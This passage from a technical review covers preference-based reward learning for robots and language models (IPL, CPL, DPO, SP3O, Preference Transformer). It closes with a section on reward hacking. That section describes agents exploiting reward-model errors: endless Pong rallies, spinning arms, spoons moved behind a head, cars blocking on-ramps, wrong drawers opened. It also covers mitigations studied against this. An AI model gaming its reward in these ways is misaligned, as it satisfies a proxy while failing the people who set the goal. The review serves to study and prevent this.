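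If the learned function is an advantage, the agent can pick the action with the highest advantage without a reinforcement learning stage. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) accepts that maximising a learned advantage leads to an equivalent best policy, but it uses contrastive preference learning, a regret-based method that trains the policy directly.

### What the teacher expects of the agent

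In presenting SP3O, Assmus and colleagues object that regret compares a clip with perfect behaviour, which the teacher may not know. Their model scores a clip by its summed reward plus the return the agent would probably get afterwards if it kept its current policy, so the teacher only has to extrapolate from what is on the screen. If the robot wastes half its steps, it will need 14 more after the first clip and 26 after the second. The scores are −17 and −29, so the first clip still scores higher.

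*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* generalises this idea by replacing the best policy in the regret formula with the policy the teacher expects the agent to follow. It gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A teacher who expects perfect driving prefers the cliff road. If the trained car drives worse than expected, following that preference could send it off the cliff.

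The paper argues that teachers should judge clips by what the agent will be capable of after training. In its synthetic experiments, agents often did worse when the teacher assumed perfect behaviour. But nobody knows in advance how capable the agent will be, and the paper offers this standard as a theoretical reference point, not something to calculate.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues take the opposite approach, which is to leave the algorithm alone and change how people answer. They tried three ways of doing this:

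- Showing people each clip's summed reward or regret made their answers follow the chosen model closely, but this requires knowing the reward already.
- Training people to judge by one model also worked. However, it failed when people had to apply the training to a new task, possibly because they were tired.
- Rewording the question had a significant effect only for some models in some settings.

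In 2017, Christiano and colleagues similarly told contractors judging Atari clips to ignore how the agent had reached its starting position. With this approach, researchers could keep whichever model is easiest to compute.

### Earlier steps and decisive moments

Regret still treats a clip as a sum of separate steps. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, question this. A person watches a clip in order, so earlier events can affect how later ones look, and a striking moment can outweigh everything else. Their model scores a clip by

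w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

where H is the number of steps. The reward r for a step depends on everything in the clip up to that point. The weight w depends on the whole clip, including what comes later, and the weights sum to 1. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, computes both. The standard model is the special case in which all the weights are equal and each reward ignores the past.

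Suppose a walking robot in one clip earns rewards of 1, 1, 1 and then −1 for falling over, while a robot in a second clip earns 0.4 in each of four steps. The plain sums are 2 and 1.6, so under the standard model the first clip is more likely to be preferred, despite the fall. If the fall has a weight of 0.7 and the other three steps have weights of 0.1 each, the first clip scores −0.4 and the second scores 0.4, so the model now ranks the second clip higher.

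Kim and colleagues made 100 to 1,000 comparisons per dataset themselves and used them to train agents offline. The table shows average scores for ant mazes and walking robots, and success rates for robot-arm tasks.

| Tasks | True reward | Standard model, people | Preference Transformer, people | Standard model, synthetic | Preference Transformer, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant mazes | 59 | 20 | 49 | 26 | 50 |
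| Hopper and walker | 84 | 62 | 84 | 80 | 80 |
| Robot arm | 79 | 73 | 75 | 77 | 78 |

A better account of human judgement can't fully explain the large gain in the mazes. The synthetic teacher judged clips by the unweighted sum of their rewards, as the standard model assumes, and the Preference Transformer still scored almost twice as high. Kim and colleagues suggest that access to the history produces a reward that is easier to learn from.

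An older kind of network, which remembers the past but weights all steps equally, scored 24 in the mazes with human answers, so memory alone didn't produce the gain. The weights may not have produced it either, because the two networks also differ in design. The weights rose at sensible moments, such as when the ant turned towards the goal or flipped over. The agent trains on the rewards r alone, so the weights affect only how the reward model learns.

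The best evidence that the past matters comes from a hopper robot that learned from 300 comparisons to do two backflips in one jump. An agent whose reward model ignored the past failed to learn this. Whether a second rotation is good depends on how many the robot has already done, which can't be seen from a single moment.

### Dividing the credit

A comparison between two clips constrains only their total rewards. If a three-step clip should total 3, the reward model can give the steps 1, 1 and 1, or 3, 0 and 0, and the teacher's answer fits both equally well. But the agent learns from the rewards for individual steps, so the reward model also has to divide each clip's total correctly among its steps, which is a credit assignment problem.

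*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) adds an assumption about which steps in a clip deserve the credit. Verma and Metcalf train a transformer to predict the next state from the steps before it. They use its attention weights to measure how much each step contributed to the prediction, and assume that a person would have noticed the steps that contributed most. They then divide the clip's predicted total reward among the steps in proportion to these weights, and penalise the reward model for departing from the resulting targets. If the total is 10 and the attention weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, the targets are 1, 1, 6 and 2.

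The method builds on PEBBLE. In tests with a synthetic teacher, it raised the average normalised success rate on Meta-World from 0.56 to 0.66 and the normalised return on the DeepMind Control Suite from 0.48 to 0.59. On a window-opening task, it did better with 20% of the teacher's answers wrong than PEBBLE did with none wrong. Sharing the credit equally did about as well as plain PEBBLE, so the proportions seem to matter. When the researchers made the credit rule so strong that the comparisons no longer counted, the agent learned nothing.

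Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that they are assuming people notice the moments the network weights most heavily. These results don't show that people do, since the synthetic teacher weighted every step equally. Another problem is that the rule gives all the targets in a clip the same sign, because attention weights can't be negative. If a robot falls over in an otherwise good clip, the rule pushes the reward for the fall upwards, possibly by a lot, since a fall is useful for predicting what comes next.

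Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, avoid dividing the credit at all. They argue that a model trained on totals for whole clips is unreliable when asked about single steps, so the policy should learn from whole clips too. Their method works offline:

1. A network learns an advantage for each step, fitted so that the totals predict the teacher's answers, as in the regret model.
2. Each recorded clip gets a weight of exp(A / λ), where A is its total advantage. With λ = 1, a clip that scores 2 points more than another gets 7.4 times the weight.
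3. The policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, and every action in a clip counts according to the clip's weight.

A small λ makes the policy imitate only a few top clips, and a large one makes it imitate good and bad clips alike. The program therefore sets λ so that a chosen share of the clips, 10% in the Meta-World experiments, substantially influences the policy.

On ten Meta-World tasks with 500 synthetic comparisons, the average success rate was 78%. Weighting each action by its own advantage instead lowered the rate to 67% with a simple network and 63% with a transformer. With 50 comparisons, the same change lowered it from about 51% to between 40% and 44%. The researchers also took a fixed advantage function that had been trained on 64-step clips and updated the policy with shorter and shorter pieces. Success fell steadily from 78% with 64-step pieces to 64% with 8-step pieces.

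This is strong evidence that the scores for single steps were unreliable, at least with this kind of data. The recorded clips came from four policies of different skill, so a clip tended to be good or bad throughout, and giving all its actions the same weight did little harm. Taranovic and colleagues expect weights for single steps to work better when a clip mixes good and bad actions. A clip in which a robot grasps a cup perfectly and then drops it would be a hard case for PAWS, because the policy would learn to imitate the grasp and the drop equally.

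In the same experiments, the Preference Transformer averaged 73.5% with 500 comparisons. A method that used the same offline algorithm but scored each step separately averaged 70.7%. That gap is much smaller than the one Kim and colleagues found in the ant mazes.

Ten people who did not write the paper also made 50 comparisons each on two of the tasks. On the door-opening task, the two versions of PAWS succeeded 82% and 86% of the time, compared with 77% for the Preference Transformer. On the button-pressing task, the three success rates were within two percentage points of each other.

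### Benchmarks that share the assumption

Despite these criticisms, PEBBLE matched ordinary reinforcement learning on many tasks using the standard model, and recent methods such as *SENIOR* still use it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who include the inventors of the regret model, grant that the standard model remains appealing because it is simpler and so much research builds on it.

But most of those results come from synthetic teachers that pick the clip with the higher summed reward, so the assumption is true by construction. The results show that an algorithm can recover a reward from such answers, but they can't show whether people answer that way. Evaluations of the alternatives sometimes have the same limitation. The synthetic labels for PAWS, for example, came from an expert policy's action probabilities, which correspond to advantages, so the teacher followed the model that PAWS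 assumes.

Few tests have used human answers, and their results disagree. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the standard model's average score on the hopper and walker datasets fell from 80 with synthetic answers to 62 with human ones, which suggests that its assumptions hurt its performance. Most of that drop came from a single hopper dataset, where the score fell from 63 to 12 and varied widely between runs. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a standard reward model did as well with crowd workers' answers as with synthetic ones on nine locomotion datasets.

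The type of task may explain some of this. If the reward for each step is running speed, a clip with a higher sum usually shows better decisions, so summed reward and regret should rank most clips the same way. They rank clips differently when every step carries the same penalty and only the direction of travel matters, as with the robot and its goal, or when a clip ends just before a fall.

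## Learning a policy without a separate reward model

Almost all the methods described so far fit a reward model to the teacher's answers and then run reinforcement learning on its output. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, count up to four networks in such a system: a policy, one or two Q-functions and the reward model. Errors in the reward model pass into the Q-function and then into the policy. The reward model also needs a suitable size, learning rate and stopping point. In their tests, agents did worse when the reward model trained for too few steps or for so many that it overfitted. Finding the right stopping point usually requires a held-back set of comparisons, which adds work when a person has to answer them.

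Reinforcement learning then adds its own difficulties. Estimates of how to improve the policy vary widely from one batch of experience to the next, and a Q-function that trains on its own predictions can become unstable. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) argue that these problems have largely limited preference-based learning to robots with few sensor readings and language models that give a single response. Wang and colleagues, whose method learned the ant maze, also see a separate reward model as a potential information bottleneck. A reward reduces each step to one number, so it can lose what the preferred runs show about where the agent should go.

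### Recovering the reward from the Q-function

Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) removes the reward model but keeps the Q-function. The Bellman equation says that the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′)]

Reinforcement learning normally uses this equation to compute Q from r. IPL turns it round:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × E[V(s′)]

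If an action has a Q-value of 10, the next state is worth 9 and γ is 0.99, the implied reward is 10 − 8.91 = 1.09. For any fixed policy, reward functions and Q-functions correspond one to one, so a system that learns both stores the same information twice. IPL adds up the implied rewards in each clip, puts the sums into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the Q-function until its predictions match the teacher's answers.

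However, a Q-function can match every answer and still be the Q-function of a bad policy, because V depends on how the agent behaves after the current step. IPL therefore alternates between fitting Q to the answers and updating V with an ordinary offline algorithm, which moves V towards the values of a better policy.

Because the reward has no fixed zero point, the Q-values could also climb indefinitely without fitting the answers any worse. With γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every reward raises every Q-value by 100. IPL prevents this climb with a penalty proportional to the square of the implied reward, which pulls rewards towards zero. Without the penalty, the average score fell from 74 to 10 on one hopper dataset and from 60 to 5 on a walker dataset.

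Hejna and Sadigh prove that IPL finds the best policy for the reward that fits the answers under this penalty. The proof assumes that the environment is small enough to list every state and action, and that the penalty applies to all of them. With neural networks, the program can apply the penalty only to recorded steps.

### Turning the answers into a loss on the policy

Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) also drops the Q-function and trains nothing but the policy. It starts from the regret model, in which the teacher's choice depends on each clip's total advantage. Write adv for the optimal advantage of a step, and Σ for a sum over the steps in a clip:

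P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(Σ adv in B − Σ adv in A)]

CPL then borrows a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the framework behind SAC, where the agent earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied. If α is the size of the bonus, the best policy π* satisfies

π*(a | s) = exp[adv(s, a) / α], which means adv(s, a) = α × log π*(a | s)

Substituting this into the first formula removes the advantage. The policy being trained, π, takes the place of the unknown π*, and the loss when the teacher prefers A is

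loss = −log P(A over B) = log[1 + exp(α × Σ log π in B − α × Σ log π in A)]

This is the usual two-way classification loss, with the log-probabilities of the agent's actions in place of rewards. The full version also discounts later steps in the clip.

In an example with two clips of two steps each and α = 1, the policy gives the actions in clip A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in clip B 0.3 and 0.2. The log-probabilities add up to −1.61 for A and −2.81 for B, so the predicted chance that the teacher prefers A is 77%. The loss is 0.26 if the teacher picks A and 1.47 if the teacher picks B. When the teacher picks A, training makes A's actions more likely and B's less likely. If the probabilities move to 0.6 and 0.5 for A and 0.2 and 0.1 for B, the prediction rises to 94% and the loss falls to 0.06.

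The zero-point problem disappears because the probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to 1, so no constant can be added to their logarithms. With unlimited answers from a teacher who follows the regret model, CPL finds the best policy for that teacher's reward. Hejna and colleagues prove only that, with fewer answers, CPL finds the best policy for some reward, which may not be the teacher's.

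The loss does not determine how much probability the policy gives to actions that appear in no comparison. Hejna and colleagues give the example of a single state with three actions, where the teacher has compared only the first two and preferred each equally often. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% fit these answers perfectly, and so do 10%, 10% and 80%, but the second policy would mostly take an action that nobody has judged. To address this, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected clip's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5 and α = 1, the loss is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second, so training favours actions in the data.

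Dividing credit among the steps of a clip remains difficult. Apart from discounting, CPL's loss raises the log-probability of every action in the preferred clip equally, including any mistakes, and only other comparisons can correct this. Taranovic and colleagues found that scores for single steps were unreliable when training used only clip totals, and CPL also learns its action probabilities from clip totals.

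CPL also relies on the teacher to judge long-run consequences. Reinforcement learning estimates these by passing value back from later states to earlier ones. CPL uses no information from beyond the end of a clip, because the regret model assumes that the teacher has already taken the future into account. If the teacher judges only what the clip shows, no later step in training corrects the omission.

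### Why a single response is easier

Many developers of language models use a closely related method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which also appeared in 2023. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt and treats each whole response as one action. It scores a response by how much more likely the model is to give it than before training. The IPL and CPL papers each show that DPO is a special case of their method in which the clips are one step long and start in the same state.

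This setting avoids most of the difficulties of control. There is no next state, so the advantage of a response is its reward minus the value of the prompt. Both responses share the prompt, so its value cancels when their advantages are compared. If the prompt has a value of 4 and the responses have rewards of 5 and 3, their advantages are 1 and −1, and the difference is 2 whether the teacher judges by reward or by regret. The method also doesn't have to account for how one action affects later ones, or for chance events in between. In robot control, by contrast, the clips being compared usually begin in different states, and each action changes what the robot can do next.

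A conversation over several turns is closer to a control problem, because an early reply affects what the user says next. Hejna and colleagues suggest that CPL could handle such conversations, but in 2023 they knew of no dataset of preferences over several turns.

### Learning online with SP3O

CPL learns from a fixed dataset, and so does IPL in most of its experiments. SP3O, which Assmus and colleagues proposed in 2026, collects new clips and answers throughout training:

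1. The current policy, which serves as the reference, plays several episodes. The program cuts them into clips and pairs the clips at random.
2. Several teachers judge each pair. If a share p of them prefer the first clip, the program estimates the difference in quality as D = ln[p / (1 − p)].
3. The policy trains on these estimates for several updates, then becomes the new reference, and the cycle starts again.

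The policy trains to increase the average, over all pairs, of

D × [π(clip 1) / π_ref(clip 1)] × [π_prev(clip 2) / π_ref(clip 2)]

where π(clip) is the product of the probabilities that a policy gives to the actions in the clip, π_ref is the reference policy and π_prev is the policy before the latest update. If 37 of 50 teachers prefer the first clip, D is 1.05, and the average rises when the policy makes that clip's actions more likely. If only 13 prefer it, D is −1.05, and the average rises when the policy makes them less likely. The ratios correct for the fact that the reference policy produced the clips. With them, the average estimates how much better the new policy is than the previous one. As in PPO, a limit on the ratios discourages large changes in a single round.

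Assmus and colleagues prove that clips give the same direction of improvement as whole episodes if the teacher follows their model and correctly judges what the current policy would earn after each clip. The result holds even if the environment is random and the clips start in different states, which DPO doesn't allow. But it requires the policy to be identical to the reference, which happens only at the start of each round, and it doesn't guarantee that training ends at the best policy.

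A second result explains why a middle clip length works best. With probability 1 − δ, the error in estimating a policy's value is at most

[1 / (1 − γ)] × √[L × ln(2/δ) / N] + γ^(L−1) × ν

where L is the clip length, N is the total number of steps that the teacher watches, and ν is the largest error in the teacher's guess about the future. The first term grows with L, because the same viewing time covers fewer clips. The second shrinks, because the guess concerns a more distant and more heavily discounted future. With γ = 0.99, the weight on ν falls from 0.96 for 5-step clips to 0.61 for 50-step clips. In tests on the half-cheetah, the best clip length rose as the teacher watched more steps, as the formula predicts.

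Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three other methods without a reward model, including an online version of DPO, on three simulated robots. They varied episode length and ran each setting 100 times. On the swimmer, SP3O improved as episodes got longer, while the other three got worse. On the ant, online DPO improved too. With the longest episodes, SP3O came first on all three robots for at least one of the three clip lengths tried.

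These tests helped SP3O a great deal. The synthetic teacher answered every pair 50 times and judged what would follow a clip by what actually happened in the rest of the episode, which a person watching the clip wouldn't know. Each method could also show the teacher the same number of steps, so SP3O got more answers because its clips were shorter. With 1,000-step episodes and 50-step clips, SP3O would use 900 pairs per update, or 4.5 million answers over the 100 updates. DPO's whole-episode pairs would need 225,000 answers, while PEBBLE learned to walk from 1,400.

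The language-model task was to make GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters, produce less toxic text. SP3O compared single sentences, while online DPO and P3O, an earlier method that SP3O generalises, compared whole continuations. A toxicity classifier supplied the preferences. With continuations of up to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), SP3O consistently reached lower toxicity than DPO for the same amount of change to the model, and about the same toxicity as P3O. As continuations grew to 128 and 256 tokens, SP3O learned faster and the other two learned more slowly. Toxicity suits this approach because a sentence can be toxic by itself, whereas one sentence of a mathematical proof would be harder to judge in isolation.

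### Speed, size and scores

SP3O's experiments include no method with a reward model, so the evidence on what it costs to drop one comes from IPL and CPL.

Hejna and Sadigh tested IPL on the human comparisons that Kim and colleagues had collected for the Preference Transformer. The table averages results over eight datasets of walking robots and robot arms. All the methods used the same offline algorithm.

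| Method | Average score | Average standard deviation between runs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 81.5 | 11.0 | – |
| Standard reward model | 83.7 | 8.2 | 348,000 |
| Preference Transformer | 79.2 | 9.1 | 2,942,000 |
| IPL | 79.2 | 4.8 | 279,000 |

IPL matched the Preference Transformer with less than a tenth of the parameters, and its results varied least between runs. But a well-tuned standard reward model scored higher than both and was only 25% larger than IPL. That result also weakens the case for the Preference Transformer. On the hopper dataset where Kim and colleagues' standard model scored 12, Hejna and Sadigh's version averaged 70, though its scores varied widely between runs. Hejna and Sadigh attribute the higher score to careful tuning and training on cropped clips.

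On five Meta-World tasks with synthetic answers, IPL averaged 41 with 500 comparisons, against 44 for the standard reward model, and 63 with 4,000 comparisons, against 60. IPL's performance sometimes peaked early and then declined. Hejna and Sadigh suggest that this happens because the implied reward and the policy both keep changing during training.

When learning from camera images, Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) had 2.1 million parameters and trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 9.6 million parameters and 16.5 hours for a reward model with offline reinforcement learning. Hejna and colleagues tested both systems on six Meta-World tasks, giving each 20,000 clips and 10,000 comparisons. CPL did better on five tasks when the agent received exact positions, but the two systems were about equal on most tasks when the agent worked from images.

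CPL's lead was larger with 2,500 clips and an answer for every possible pair. That makes 3.1 million comparisons, and even a perfectly efficient ranking of 2,500 clips would take about 24,600 answers. The synthetic teacher also had unusually good information, because it computed regret from an agent that already succeeded at the task every time. Its answers therefore followed CPL's assumption. Hejna and colleagues argue that such answers should help the reward model as well, since an advantage is an easy reward to learn from.

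With 100 or 500 human answers on four hopper and walker datasets, CPL averaged 85, the standard reward model 80 and the Preference Transformer 88. CPL did much better than the others on one hopper dataset (109, against 87 and 89) and much worse on one walker dataset (48, against 72 and 77). Hejna and colleagues suspect that the one person who labelled the walker clips followed fixed rules that don't match the regret model.

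### Experience that no teacher has judged

A reward model can score any recorded step, so PEBBLE can relabel its replay buffer and offline methods can label datasets far larger than the set of compared clips. A reward model can also be reused to train a new agent. If a robot gets a heavier arm, a reward for keeping a cup upright still applies, but the old policy and Q-function may not, because both depend on how the arm responds.

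IPL loses the least by dropping the separate reward model, because it can still compute an implied reward for any recorded step, and it updates V on unlabelled data as well as on the compared clips. CPL's loss uses only compared clips. With just 100 or 500 human answers, Hejna and colleagues first trained another network to predict which of two whole clips the teacher would choose, then used it to label many more pairs. This network is still a separate model whose errors pass into the policy, although it isn't a reward model in the usual sense because it doesn't score single steps.

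SP3O trains on each batch of answers for a few updates and then needs a new batch. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method to tasks where feedback is easy to get. They suggest that a learned model of the teacher's preferences could reduce the number of questions but might bring back some of the problems of a reward model.

All three methods also struggle when the data cover few of the relevant situations. The offline algorithm that IPL builds on and CPL's λ both keep the policy close to recorded behaviour, but the agent can't learn from either what to do in states missing from the dataset. CPL's main datasets avoided this problem because they came from policies that already succeeded about half the time. SP3O can gather new data, but it explores only through the randomness in its policy. If none of its clips come near the goal, the agent can't learn from the answers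 how to reach it.

Yang and colleagues ran a harder test with only ten comparisons per task. In their Meta-World datasets, 5% of the episodes came from a noisy scripted policy, and the rest came from a version of it that acted at random most of the time. Over ten tasks, IPL averaged 56 and CPL 57, well above the Preference Transformer's 31. OPRIDE, which keeps its reward models and uses them to choose the comparisons, scored higher than each of them on nine tasks. On the pushing task, IPL and CPL scored about 39, while an offline agent with every reward set to zero scored 57.5.

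Dropping the reward model therefore makes most sense when comparisons are plentiful, the recorded behaviour is already fairly good, and the networks are large enough for the savings to matter. The case for dropping it is much weaker with only a few hundred human comparisons and a large store of unlabelled experience. CPL needed an extra model there, and IPL did no better on average than a carefully tuned reward model.

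## Agents that exploit errors in the reward model

Even a carefully tuned reward model will be wrong about some behaviour, and an agent that searches for high reward tends to find that behaviour. Reward exploitation means scoring highly under the reward model by doing something the teacher did not want. Many researchers call it reward hacking, and those who work on language models often call it overoptimisation.

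### Telling exploitation from other failures

Ibarz and colleagues distinguish four possible causes of a poor benchmark score: the reward model fits the answers badly, the agent fails to maximise the learned reward, the teacher makes mistakes, or the teacher wants something other than a high score. The contractors who judged Montezuma's Revenge penalised deaths, so an agent that plays safe in that game may be doing what they asked even if it scores few points.

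Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used two checks to distinguish exploitation from other failures. They tested the reward model on comparisons it had not trained on, to rule out a bad fit. They also used the model to score an agent trained on the learned reward and another trained on the true reward. If the first agent behaves badly but gets the higher predicted reward, it has succeeded at the wrong objective. In one half-cheetah experiment, the first agent had a predicted return of 191, against 816 for the second, so the reinforcement learning had failed there.

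*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formally defines reward hacking. The definition requires the imperfect reward to correlate with the true one over the steps taken by a base policy, which represents familiar behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the imperfect reward earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulator, average speed is a sensible measure of traffic flow as long as cars drive normally. Self-driving cars trained to maximise it blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast but left other drivers stuck.

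### Why agents find the errors

The teacher's answers constrain the reward model only near the clips in the comparisons. Elsewhere the model will rate some behaviour too low and some too high. An agent mostly avoids behaviour rated too low, so it may miss an opportunity, but these errors don't steer it towards bad behaviour. Ratings that are too high can, because the agent seeks out the behaviour that receives them.

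A small average error is therefore little protection. Suppose one step in 10,000 of the training data is of some odd kind, and the reward model overrates each such step by 100 points. Across the data, this adds an average error of only 0.01 points per step. If the agent learns to repeat the odd step all the time, the error becomes 100 points per step. (Overestimated Q-values attract an agent in a similar way, which is the problem that STAR's cautious values address, but they can arise even when the reward is correct.)

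The 2017 Pong agent that played endless rallies exploited errors in its reward model, which had been trained only on comparisons from early play. Ibarz and colleagues studied this problem directly in 2018. For each of nine Atari games, they took the reward model from the most successful run with the full schedule of comparisons, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward models, even though learning should be easier when the agent never has to follow a half-trained reward model. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where their predicted reward rose during training while their game scores collapsed.

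The original agents had sometimes exploited errors too. Their scores occasionally fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when some of the teacher's answers were wrong. But later comparisons included clips of the new behaviour, the teacher marked them as worse, and the next update corrected the reward. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. A new agent presumably plays the game differently and encounters errors that no earlier comparison had exposed.

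### Accurate predictions and bad policies

Tien and colleagues looked for the features behind such errors. They took skilled policies for three simulated robots, replaced anywhere from none to all of their actions with random ones, and had a synthetic teacher compare the resulting runs. Reward models trained on 52,326 comparisons per task predicted the teacher's answers to unseen comparisons very well, but the agents trained on those models did badly.

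| Task | Accuracy on unseen answers | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. The true reward depended on the distance to the target and the size of the action, but in the training runs, higher speed happened to coincide with slightly higher reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. The arm spun much faster than in any training run, so this small weight produced a large predicted reward.

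The feeding robot moved its spoon towards the person's mouth and then past it to behind the head. Suppose the spoon is d centimetres in front of the mouth, with d negative when the spoon is behind it. The correct reward is −|d|, but the reward model learned −d. Both give the same ranking in front of the mouth, and nearly all the training runs approached from there. When the spoon is behind the head at d = −20, the correct reward is −20 but the learned reward is +20.

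These are cases of causal confusion, where a model relies on something that merely accompanies what the teacher cares about. Removing irrelevant features from the reward model's input greatly improved the reaching agent. It didn't help the feeding agent, because there the model misused a relevant feature, the distance to the mouth. Hiding the features that describe the food also did harm. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the contents, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. An agent that lacked the same features but had the true reward succeeded 99% of the time.

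Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate on feeding from 6% to 60%, but hardly helped with scratching. The largest dataset contains less information than its size suggests, because it consists of every pair from just 324 runs, and a complete ranking of 324 runs carries only about 2,240 bits. On the half-cheetah, whose reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the confusion disappeared with the larger datasets.

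A more recent experiment, *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026), uses human answers and a planner instead of a trained agent. The planner starts from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. At every step, it samples 256 action sequences close to that policy's plan, scores them with the reward model and acts on a weighted average. Giving more of the weight to the top-scoring sequences makes the search optimise the score more strongly. The imitating policy opened a drawer in all 10 of its runs. With a reward model trained on one author's 300 comparisons, strong search failed to open it in all 20 runs, although the model correctly predicted 97% of unseen answers. The same search with the true reward raised the return from 898 to 1,090.

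The author had called 55 of the 300 pairs too close to judge. When the researchers ordered every pair by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, but it never did when they left out those 55 pairs. The planner chooses among plans that differ only slightly, so it seems to need the distinctions that people find hardest to make. Another reward model, trained on 500 synthetic answers, predicted 88% of unseen answers, but its scores for the planner's candidate plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. On a window-opening task, however, harder search improved the true return at every number of comparisons tested.

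An agent can exploit errors in the reward model while its success rate rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open a middle drawer, using rewards from *Robometer*. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of success raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. On a physical arm, policies trained with *Robometer* opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, up from 8%. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition would not cover this case if the true reward were the success rate, because that rate improved.

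*Robometer* scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer. Before the policy was trained, the average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Training makes outcomes with above-average scores more common, so successes and wrong-drawer failures both increased, while attempts that achieved little became less common. This suggests a check that takes little effort, which is to label 120 to 512 attempts by the untrained policy and look for a kind of failure that scores higher than the attempts it could replace. The check gave the right answer in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies.

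### How far an agent can safely move

Luo and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Fluri and colleagues from 2025, that a reward model with low prediction error can still lead to a policy far from the best one. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem gives conditions under which a policy is safe. Write r for the correlation between the imperfect reward and the true one under the base policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [predicted gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

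Both gains are improvements over the base policy, each measured in standard deviations of its own reward. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how differently the two policies divide their time among states and actions. The theorem requires r to be positive and the new policy to do only things that the base policy has some chance of doing.

Suppose r is 0.8. If the new policy spends 2% of its time on steps that take up 1% of the base policy's time, and otherwise behaves the same, χ² is 0.01 and the penalty inside the brackets is 0.06. If it spends half its time on those steps, χ² is 24 and the penalty is almost 3, so the predicted reward must rise by almost 3 standard deviations before the theorem rules out a loss. This is a worst case, so the agent may do better, but we can't tell whether it will from the reward model's accuracy on familiar steps.

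Bakshi and Bose prove a similar limit for planners. If the reward model's scores for the candidate plans do not correlate positively with the plans' true returns, no method of choosing among them guarantees an improvement.

Experiments on language models had already traced how performance changes with distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. The gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point, and eventually fell. Bakshi and Bose found that much the same curve fits robots. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the planner's choices and its unweighted samples, the gain is roughly

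a × d − b × d²

which peaks at d = a / 2b. On the two walking robots, the true return rose and then fell. On the drawer task, with 500 synthetic answers, a was negative, so any search made things worse.

### Penalties for unfamiliar behaviour

The theorem suggests subtracting a penalty that grows with χ². Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on three simulators with flawed hand-written rewards, so the results concern exploitation in general rather than rewards learned from comparisons specifically. They compared a penalty on unfamiliar actions with one on unfamiliar combinations of state and action. The table gives true returns, where higher (less negative) is better.

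| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.3 | −57.4 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| Pandemic control | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.3 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, but only the one that included states improved on the base policy in all three tasks. Slightly reducing each insulin dose is a small change in action, but it can push a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The table shows the best penalty strength for each method, which can't be identified without the true reward.

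Tien and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. They trained a network to tell familiar steps from unfamiliar ones and subtracted a penalty based on its output, but the agent behaved even worse because it exploited errors in that network as well. This may be because they trained the network only once, in advance, while Laidlaw and colleagues kept retraining theirs as the policy changed.

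Staying close to the starting policy also can't correct a reward that is wrong about familiar behaviour. The wrong-drawer failures in *CriticHack* were already common before training, and they increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point. Luo and colleagues instead fixed the reward by rendering each simulated attempt again with every drawer except the correct one in its original position, so that opening the wrong one earned nothing. Wrong-drawer failures then rose no more than they did when the simulator's own record of success was the reward.

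### Pessimism and ensembles

Pessimism lowers the reward wherever the reward model is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine an ensemble's predictions: average them, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of their variance from the average. Suppose three models predict 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for one action and 0.2, 1.2 and 2.2 for another. The averages are 1.0 and 1.2, which favours the second action. The lowest predictions are 0.9 and 0.2, and subtracting the variance from each average gives 0.99 and 0.53. Both pessimistic rules therefore favour the first action.

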